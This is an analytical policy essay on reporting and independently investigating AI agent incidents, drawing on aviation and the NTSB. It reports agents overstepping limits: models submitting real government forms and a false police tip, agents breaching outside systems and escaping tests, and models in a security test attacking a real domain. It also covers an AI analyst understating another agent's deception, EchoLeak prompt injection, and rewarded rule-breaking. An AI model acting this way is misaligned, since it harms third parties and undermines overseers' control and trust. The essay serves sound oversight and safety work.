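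A federal reporting law would take time to put into effect. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the detailed rule was expected that autumn, after earlier delays. In November, the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

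### Three clocks

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had taken several unintended actions during tests. In one test, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them.

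In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It used the police tip form to report a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

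Hoefer uses this episode to distinguish when an event happens, when the company detects it and when it notifies the people concerned. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for a two-month delay. Most of that delay came before detection. At least nine weeks passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, and the police heard of it at most about two and a half weeks later.

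The deadlines in the state laws and in Article 73 run from the company's discovery of an incident. If New York's 72 hours had applied to the false tip, the police would have learned of it in late September instead of early October. Such a rule can even favour poor monitoring, because the deadline never starts to run for a company that doesn't discover the incident. A regulator could also set a deadline for detection, for example by requiring developers to search the logs of any test with live internet access within seven days. A search in May might have found the first visa application before the model filed the other 19.

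Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. This prevents a repeat but makes the tests less like real use.

At other companies, the delay came after detection. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and that the company did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

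A notification deadline would have helped in Australia, and so would permission to send a short, incomplete first notice, as Article 73 allows. The victim mostly needs to know which systems an agent touched, when, and whom to call. A developer can usually provide that long before it knows why the agent did it. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for developers to coordinate with the affected parties (practice 8). This comes before notifying government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10), which is sensible while an intruder may still be inside somebody's network.

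### What companies must report

According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws by the end of November. Yet Johnson reported in October that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. If the threshold produces no reports from such a summer, regulators cannot use it to track whether the problem is growing.

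*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable. If ten developers each reported 500 near misses a year and a reviewer spent an hour on each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff, which addresses the usual worry that trivial reports would overwhelm the authority. American nuclear regulators already screen reports in this way.

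A better objection is that reporting burdens the developer. If every near miss requires a form, a lawyer's approval and a 72-hour deadline, each new monitor a company installs creates more work for it. A regulator could avoid this by accepting near misses in a monthly batch, with a few lines on each, and keeping the short deadlines for events that did harm or might still be doing it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, includes both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels in one design. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also combine the two and add reports from the public, who may be the first to see the damage.

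Kara also wants the rules to include incidents during training, testing and internal use. This matters because many of the failures that came to light in 2026 happened in tests. Article 73 applies to systems already on the European market, so it would generally not cover a prototype that escapes from a laboratory. But an agent that breaks into someone's server does the same harm whether or not it is for sale. Developers can fairly reply that they need somewhere to let models misbehave. A rule can allow for this by exempting bad behaviour that stays inside a sealed test and requiring a report when it gets out, or when it stays in only by luck.

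It is also unclear which companies the duty should cover. The RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that regulators should look instead at how autonomous a system is, where people use it and what tools it has. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The false murder tip also supports their argument. It came from one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it reached the police because the model had a web browser and a loose instruction.

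One advantage of a training compute threshold is that a company can know before it starts whether the law will apply. "Autonomy" is harder to measure, and a vague test makes disputes likely in the hours when a report is due. A law could combine the two approaches. Developers above a compute threshold would have to have a reporting system, and any business whose agent gets into someone else's systems would have to report that event, whatever the model's size.

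### One recipient or several, confidential or public

American companies already have to deal with different agencies' forms when they report cyber incidents. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the federal government's own count of 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three of the 22 federal agencies that require reports accept another agency's form. Companies may also have to notify every state with affected residents and foreign governments, including India's, which requires notice within six hours.

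By mid-October 2026, AI reporting had begun to split in the same way. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for labs to flag incidents. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices with their own channels for incidents and near misses. A developer in California with customers in Europe may also have to report to California and EU authorities.

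Healey proposes setting each report's deadline and contents according to its purpose. An agency that could help stop an attack in progress needs a telephone call within hours, even if the root cause is still unknown. Engineers at another company who want to avoid the same fault need the root cause and can wait a month for it. Someone counting incidents to see whether agents are becoming more dangerous needs consistent categories, and annual reports may be enough. A single deadline for all three would produce either early reports full of guesses or useful reports that come too late.

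Sending one form to several recipients would be better than reporting to only one. The engineers on duty wouldn't have to fill in five forms at night, and no single agency could suppress a report. In November, NIST still listed information sharing as future work, along with how to divide responsibilities among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

Companies report more frankly when their reports are confidential, but the public learns less. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. Removing names protects an AI developer less well than it protects a pilot, who is one of hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a sentence about a coding agent with millions of users may identify one of them. Whoever runs a confidential system for frontier developers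 will have to withhold some technical detail for a time or accept that informed readers can guess which company is involved.

Developers also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how the companies use it. An agent that escapes a test without an attacker's help does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so the agreement may need another category.

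Publishing everything immediately would be a mistake, because attackers could use a detailed account of how an agent broke in to do the same until the victims have fixed the vulnerability. A company could first send a confidential notice, then publish a summary once the danger has passed, and give written reasons for anything it still withholds.

### Why a company might avoid writing things down

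A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same document.

In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

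The FTC may well have good grounds to ask for evidence, because customers rely on what these companies tell them about safety and the agency can't check those claims without it. But an engineer might find a password in a folder that AI agents can read, and remember warning a manager about that folder in March. Writing this down would let the company fix the habit that let the warning lapse. She also knows that she could later be questioned under oath about what she wrote, so it would be natural for her to phone the manager instead.

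Lawyers have already changed how companies write about cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who handle breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, so that nobody could obtain whatever they wrote in a lawsuit. As a result, later victims can't learn from the breach.

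A company can reach this decision by ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that a frank written analysis of a near miss would cut the chance of a $20 million accident from 5% to 2%, which is worth

20,000,000 × 0.03 = $600,000.

Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit or an investigation, in which the analysis would add $10 million to the company's costs. The expected cost of writing it is $1 million, so the company is $400,000 better off if it writes nothing. If five other developers could each have cut their expected losses by the same $600,000 after reading the analysis, society loses another $3 million.

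Fining developers for not reporting failures helps only if they are likely to be caught. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to report. With a one in five chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $200,000, which is too little to change the decision in this example. Legal protection that cut the extra exposure from $10 million to $3 million would change it, because the expected cost of writing would fall to $300,000.

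### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

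The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. The FAA pays most of the cost, but NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, receives the reports, removes the names and issues alerts about hazards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year, and it has received more than two million.

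Under an FAA advisory circular, the agency will not use a report to NASA as evidence in enforcement action against the person who made it. When the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person had no finding of violation in the previous five years, and they filed the report within ten days. The ten days run from the violation or from the date when the person became aware of it or should have been. An AI law could use the same "should have been" wording to cover companies whose monitoring is slow.

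The protection excludes accidents, crimes, and conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence. NASA passes reports of accidents, with names attached, to the FAA and the accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department. The protection is therefore a form of just culture with written limits, and it is strongest for the near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about.

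The number of reports shows that hundreds of people a day will describe their own mistakes to a government body they trust. It does not measure how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report and some do so mainly for the protection.

### Whether AI developers should get a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not count against the reporter in stated ways. Kara proposes that governments pilot one for AI to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a bond that developers pay up front and get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

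The main argument for waiving penalties for reported near misses is that the government gives up little. Without the waiver, regulators would never hear about many of these near misses and so could not punish them anyway. The information they gain is also more valuable in AI than in an older industry, because there are so few accidents to study.

The aviation system supports this argument only indirectly, because it protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake was on the aircraft and so had a strong reason to avoid it. A developer's managers face no such danger, and they can weigh legal immunity against the cost of a repair. The closer precedent is another FAA programme, under which an airline that discloses its own violation can receive a letter instead of a fine. The airline must come forward before the FAA finds out, have stopped the violation at once, and carry out a full repair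 that the FAA accepts.

Without conditions like these, a safe harbour could shield negligence. A company might report a known weakness every month, leave it open because repairs would delay a release, then cite the reports as proof of good faith when an agent exploited it. The protection should lapse if the same failure recurs after the company has had time to fix it, and it should never cover a deliberate or reckless breach.

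Victims have the most to lose when the law seals incident reports. Suppose an escaped agent copies patient records from a small clinic. To win compensation, the clinic may have to show that the developer knew its test environment leaked, and the best evidence is probably the developer's own report. If that report is sealed and the developer has deleted the logs, the clinic has no evidence. Its position is already weak. Fischer and Presta note that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, which is difficult to show when an agent acted on its own, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for these attacks. This also weakens the case for protecting reports, since a company that faces little liability needs less protection from it.

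The law can ease most of this conflict by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. The 2022 law on cyberattacks keeps a company's report, and drafts written solely to prepare it, out of court, but a victim can still obtain the underlying records and question the people involved. For AI, those records are the agent's logs, so the law that creates the safe harbour should also include Kara's proposals that developers preserve specified data and that people be able to trace an agent to its operator more reliably. The clinic could then prove what the agent did and whose it was without seeing the developer's analysis. It might still struggle to prove what the managers knew, because a cautious company will put its frankest statements in the protected report and keep them out of ordinary emails.

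The protection also has to come from the right government. California could promise not to use a developer's report against it, but that promise would not stop a federal subpoena, and Congress cannot bind the European Commission. A developer that has to report to several authorities will write its reports with the least forgiving one in mind. An American pilot scheme would need at least the FTC's agreement to be of much use.

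Near misses seem the best place to start protecting those who report failures, because there are no victims whose claims the protection could weaken. For incidents that did harm, narrower protection would be enough, such as a smaller fine for a company that told the people affected within the deadline. Engineers could have broader protection than their employers, because they cannot authorise repairs and have more to fear from reporting.

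The government running the pilot should decide beforehand how it will judge the results. A rise in the number of reports would be weak evidence, because companies could file trivial ones. A better measure would be the number of serious events that victims, journalists or outside researchers revealed after a protected company had kept quiet about them. If that number stayed high, the government would be waiving penalties without getting candour in return.

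## Investigating a failure independently

A company that reports a failure within 72 hours will rarely know by then why it happened. Somebody has to reconstruct the event, test possible explanations and work out why the safeguards did not stop it. The company's own engineers can start soonest and know the system best, but their findings may embarrass them or their managers. The transport industry has dealt with this conflict of interest by leaving investigation to a body that neither runs nor regulates the system.

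### The transportation safety board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and the most serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress set it up in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in the 1970s. The department regulates transport, and investigators who work for a regulator will find it hard to report that the regulator approved an unsafe design.

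The president appoints the board's five members, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Investigators can inspect wreckage and records, and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify.

Investigators still need the manufacturer's help, because nobody else understands the vehicle as well. The NTSB therefore lets manufacturers, operators and unions join the fact-finding as "parties". These parties send technical staff, not lawyers, and do not help write the board's analysis. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published its own account of the crash. An AI investigation would depend even more on the developer and would need a similar rule.

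The board publishes its reports and most of the evidence behind them. Nobody may use a board report, including its conclusions about the cause, as evidence in a suit for damages, but the investigators' factual records are available to both sides. The 2022 law on cyberattacks similarly distinguishes a company's report from the underlying records.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. This limit has an advantage, because a board that wrote safety rules would eventually have to investigate an accident that its own rules had allowed.

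### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software and paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. Soon afterwards, Tempe's police chief said that the crash would have been hard to avoid and that Uber was probably not at fault. Three months later, police reported that it had been entirely avoidable because Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. Both explanations concerned the last few seconds before the crash, but the National Transportation Safety Board spent 20 months investigating and looked much further back.

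Its investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

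The software did not recognize that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigation, the Volvo system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

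Vasquez looked up about a second before impact. The investigators treated her distraction as something Uber should have planned for, since people monitoring a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, and Arizona barely supervised it.

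The NTSB still named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the state's poor oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The ranking is debatable, because a company that creates a job in which distraction is predictable makes the failure likely, whoever holds it. But unlike either police account, the report contained enough detail for readers to dispute the ranking.

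Many AI products now rely on a person to approve an agent's actions, so the same pattern is likely to recur. Twenty months would be too long to wait for an AI investigation, since a developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The NTSB shortens the wait by publishing preliminary facts, as it did about two months after the Tempe crash.

### The steps of an investigation

An imaginary case can show what an investigation of an AI agent involves. A water company uses an agent to plan repairs and operate valves. One night it closes the wrong valve, and 9,000 homes lose water for six hours. An employee on the night shift had approved the closure.

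The investigators first have to preserve the evidence. They stop automatic deletion, copy the records to a place the agent can't reach, and compute a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can later check for changes. They need to do this before engineers clean up, because wiping the agent's machine is a good way to contain the agent but also destroys any evidence stored there.

Routine deletion of records is another threat to an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. Anthropic took about nine weeks to notice its model's false murder tip, and under a 30-day limit the records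 of such an event would have been deleted by then. The paper suggests keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent handles money. Storing everything forever would be expensive and would intrude on users' privacy. In July 2026, a House bill proposed a legal duty to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

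The investigators then build a timeline. The approval system recorded the employee's approval at 02:12, and the valve's own clock shows that it closed at 02:14, so the agent had waited for approval. The agent seemed to have acted without permission because its clock was four minutes slow and its log put the valve's closure at 02:10.

Next, the investigators try to learn why each action made sense at the time. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker advises investigators to assume that people were trying to do a good job with what they knew. The employee received 60 requests that night, each showing a valve number and a green tick. She approved each in a few seconds, as everyone on the shift did, and nothing had gone wrong before. For the agent, the investigators ask what information it had and what its training had rewarded. It had used a map made before a pipe was moved.

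From there the investigators trace the causes up to management and regulation. The company had required two approvals until the spring, when a manager dropped one to save money. The regulator's rules required "human approval", but its inspectors had never checked how long the human had to decide. Either the manager or the regulator could have prevented the failure, and their decisions affect every other valve too.

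Investigators keep findings separate from blame throughout. "She approved the request in four seconds" is a finding, while "she was careless" is a judgement that will make her colleagues say less next time. Somebody else decides on punishment. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Someone who read only the court record would conclude that one person's conduct explained the death.

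### Hindsight and the single root cause

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes it look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. On average, people who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told the British had won put it at 57%.

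In the water company's case, hindsight makes the fatal request stand out from the other 59. Investigators can check whether it stood out beforehand by giving experienced staff all 60 requests without saying which one went wrong. If the staff can't pick it out, "she should have noticed" doesn't explain the failure.

Hindsight also encourages people to look for one root cause. Any chain of causes can be followed further back, so where an investigator stops depends partly on what the organisation is willing to hear. An investigator who stops at the employee or the map will recommend retraining or a new map, neither of which would restore the missing second approval. Leveson warns that finding a root cause gives people a satisfying but false sense of control, and they then fix one symptom at a time.

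Sometimes no single part is faulty. Ezell and colleagues note that when OpenAI tried to explain why GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it concluded that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who tested the changes one by one could have cleared all of them.

### Leveson's method and a framework for agents

Leveson's alternative, set out in her 2019 handbook, is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. Investigators first define the hazard, record the events without blame and list what they need to explain. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who was supposed to control whom and what information the controllers were supposed to get back. For the water company, the diagram runs from the regulator through the managers and the employee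 to the agent and the valves.

For each controller in the diagram, investigators establish what it was responsible for, what it did and how it understood the situation. They then look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, budget pressure or gradual change, before writing recommendations. In this case, the diagram would show that nobody above the employee received information about how quickly she was approving requests. The managers and the regulator therefore all believed that a safeguard was still working after it had stopped.

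CAST takes time and can produce dozens of findings, which lets a company fix the cheap ones and call the job done. It also gives little help with what happened inside the agent. For that, Ezell and colleagues offer a framework with three groups of causes:

- System factors are choices in building the agent: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, meaning the ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools.
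- Contextual factors are conditions in which the agent was working, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access to tools, or a web page with hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The water company's agent might have ignored a warning that its map was old (a cognitive error), or the scaffolding might have removed the warning before the model received it (a system factor). Both look the same from the street, so investigators can only tell them apart with the kinds of evidence that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping.

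| Evidence | What to keep | What it could settle about the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, the model's written reasoning, times and identifiers | Whether the warning reached the model, and what the model did with it |
| System documentation and access | Exact version and settings, training methods, a log of changes, and a way to run the same version again | Whether last week's update changed how the agent treats warnings |
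| Tool information | Each tool's version, instructions and permissions, its errors, and its state before and after use | Which map the agent opened, and why it could operate that valve |

The developer would put part of this in its incident report, with private details removed, and keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

Their example of EchoLeak shows what outsiders cannot learn without such records. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These are different faults, and public information does not show which one occurred or whether Microsoft's repair fixed it.

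The framework starts with the agent's design and doesn't separately account for a manager who cancels a second approval. Investigators who used it alone would tend to find technical explanations for what may be management failures. CAST has the opposite weakness, so a serious investigation probably needs both.

### What is different about AI

An aircraft investigator can test a broken part in a laboratory and expect the same result each time. A language model's output, by contrast, is partly random, and an agent also responds to websites, files and other agents that may have changed since the incident. If a failure occurs in one run out of 2,000, there is a 95% chance that 100 replays will all miss it. A developer that fails to reproduce an incident has therefore learned little about whether it will happen again.

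Investigators can learn more by changing one condition at a time and comparing failure rates. Suppose the valve agent closes the wrong valve in 40 of 500 replays with the old map and in 3 of 500 with the current one. The old map was clearly an important cause, though the agent sometimes errs without it. *Model Incrimination* describes a similar procedure for finding out whether an AI meant harm. Researchers read the model's reasoning for possible explanations of what it did, then change its surroundings to test them. They developed the procedure on six test environments in which models behave in worrying ways.

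The researchers cannot look up the true reason for a model's action, so they rely on separate experiments that point to the same answer. This is weaker than physical evidence such as a cracked bolt, but better than trusting the model's reasoning, which does not always reflect what produced the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this work, observes that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A developer has an interest in finding a benign explanation, which is a reason for someone else to check its experiments. Even if the explanation is benign, the harm remains and the fault may still need fixing.

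Some failures originate in training, months before the incident. An agent may break rules because, in a few hundred of its millions of practice tasks, breaking them earned a high score. Investigators would not find this in the incident's logs. They would have to search the training records, which developers guard as trade secrets.

There can also be too much evidence for people to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the outsiders OpenAI invited to study the attack on Hugging Face received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. One person reading one transcript per working day would need more than five years to finish.

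They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" and pointed out that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were investigating. Using a model to judge closely related models is a problem even if it isn't deliberately protecting them. In one case, which readers quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second analyst, asked to review that work, suggested that the first had exaggerated.

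Investigators can use models from another developer, and can plant known misconduct to measure how much the AI misses, as a company does with staged near misses. They can also read a random sample themselves, though a clean sample, like a clean safety record, doesn't rule out serious problems. If people read 60 of the 1,300 transcripts in full and found no serious misconduct that the AI had missed, there could still be about 60 transcripts with such misconduct among the rest.

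### What access investigators need

METR published a proposal for investigating AI failures on 28 July 2026, according to its list of its work. METR wants companies to track all incidents in which agents defy human intentions and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers either leading those investigations or reviewing them thoroughly.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions and safeguards, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. METR also wants investigators to look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and to judge whether the developer's planned remedy would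 deal with it.

METR lists the access this would take. Investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or work in the original environments, to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough work, METR adds ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the cause. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would usually cost too much, so investigators would probably have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model, and then argue that the result applies to the original model.

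A full investigation could take weeks or months, METR acknowledges, and a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

Some of this access conflicts with safety. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model chiefly responsible, so the outside investigators could not run it. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented them from testing explanations of the attack on the model. A developer therefore needs a sealed environment, prepared in advance, where investigators can run a dangerous model without connecting it to anything. Staff interviews are easier to arrange and should not wait, since engineers know which warnings people dismissed, and the logs may not include that.

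### An internal team or invited outsiders

An internal team can start within minutes, needs no security clearance and knows where the records are. It is good at finding a faulty setting but much less likely to report that the chief executive's deadline caused the failure, and if it does, its managers decide who reads the report. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that a developer reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but never certify its own account as final. An agent may appear to be evading its monitors because of an accident of training or a fault in the logs, and an outsider needs the evidence and expertise to challenge whichever explanation the company prefers.

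Companies can invite such outsiders themselves, as OpenAI did in 2026, when it went well beyond usual practice. The investigators spent six days on its premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps, including data gaps they had identified in their draft reports. Their questions improved the evidence behind the published account.

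The outside investigators still worked under conditions set by OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that the company chose the dates and questions in scope, excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs, and could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators were free to describe the terms of the arrangement. They also disclose that the possibility of companies no longer inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. That is admirably frank, but changing the people involved would not remove the pressure, because the company decides whether to invite outsiders again. One reader on LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent.

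In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information. Outsiders whom a company invites to investigate can list only the withheld information they know exists.

### A standing board

A board with legal powers could demand the missing records and investigate without being invited. The United States had something similar for cyberattacks from 2022 to 2025, called the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up. Its members were officials and security experts from private companies, and it completed three reviews.

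The last of them, published in April 2024, examined an intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, then found that it had no evidence for part of it. It didn't correct the explanation until months later, in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. An internal team might have reached the same conclusions, but Microsoft would have had little reason to publish them.

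The board could not compel anyone to cooperate, and many of its members worked for companies that competed with, or sold to, the companies under review. Members had to withdraw from cases involving their employers. The board's greatest weakness was that it was created by presidential order instead of by law. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. At the time, the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks, and it never finished.

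After the escapes of 2026, experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) called for a new federal investigative agency. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create one. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the proposed board would closely resemble the NTSB, with five Senate-confirmed members serving five-year terms and no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses, would employ engineers and forensic experts, and would not assign legal fault. It would also study near misses and gaps in federal oversight.

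Its reviews would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. That could exclude an attack on a private company such as Hugging Face, and would exclude harm that involves no hacking, such as harm from a flattering chatbot or a crash like the one in Tempe. The limit keeps the board's workload manageable, but limiting reviews by severity would be better, since a minor break-in at a small firm may have the same cause as a disaster elsewhere.

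Markey's bill had only Democratic support when he introduced it. In November, after a week of outages at large companies and government agencies, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Support from both parties matters more here than for most agencies, because a board that one party creates and the other abolishes cannot finish long investigations. The fate of the earlier board suggests that any such law should establish the board and set its budget, give it the power to compel evidence, and require full-time members with no stake in the industry. Even a statute offers limited protection. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, well before his term ended.

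A standing board would work alongside the other investigators. The developer's team has to secure the evidence in the first hours, and invited researchers can study the many incidents that a small board has no time for. The board should be able to take over any case above a set level of severity and inspect the work on the rest. It would also need its own computers and AI tools, because a board that had to ask developers for them would depend on the companies it was investigating. Ten inquiries a year on the scale of the one at OpenAI would use about $4 million of computing, a small sum for a federal agency.

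## Fixing the causes, restarting and sharing the lesson

Even a good investigation report improves safety only if someone at the company acts on it. That person is usually under pressure to restart the system, so they tend to choose the quickest repair. Whether the failure happens again depends largely on how far the company goes beyond that repair and whether anyone checks the result.

### Symptom, cause and process

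In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the security firm Irregular describes a test that went wrong. Its engineers invented a company for AI models to attack and gave the models the company's name and internal addresses. The name happened to match a real web domain. In most runs the models attacked only the simulated company, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain, which they could reach because the test environment had internet access.

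Blocking that domain would take minutes but fix only the symptom, since the next invented name might also belong to somebody. Cutting off the test's internet access would remove a cause, because a model that went astray could not reach outside systems. Only changing the process that let the cause through would protect tests that nobody has designed yet. That process was Irregular's background check on invented names, which missed this little-known domain. The firm could require every invented address to end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, and have someone approve internet access for each new test.

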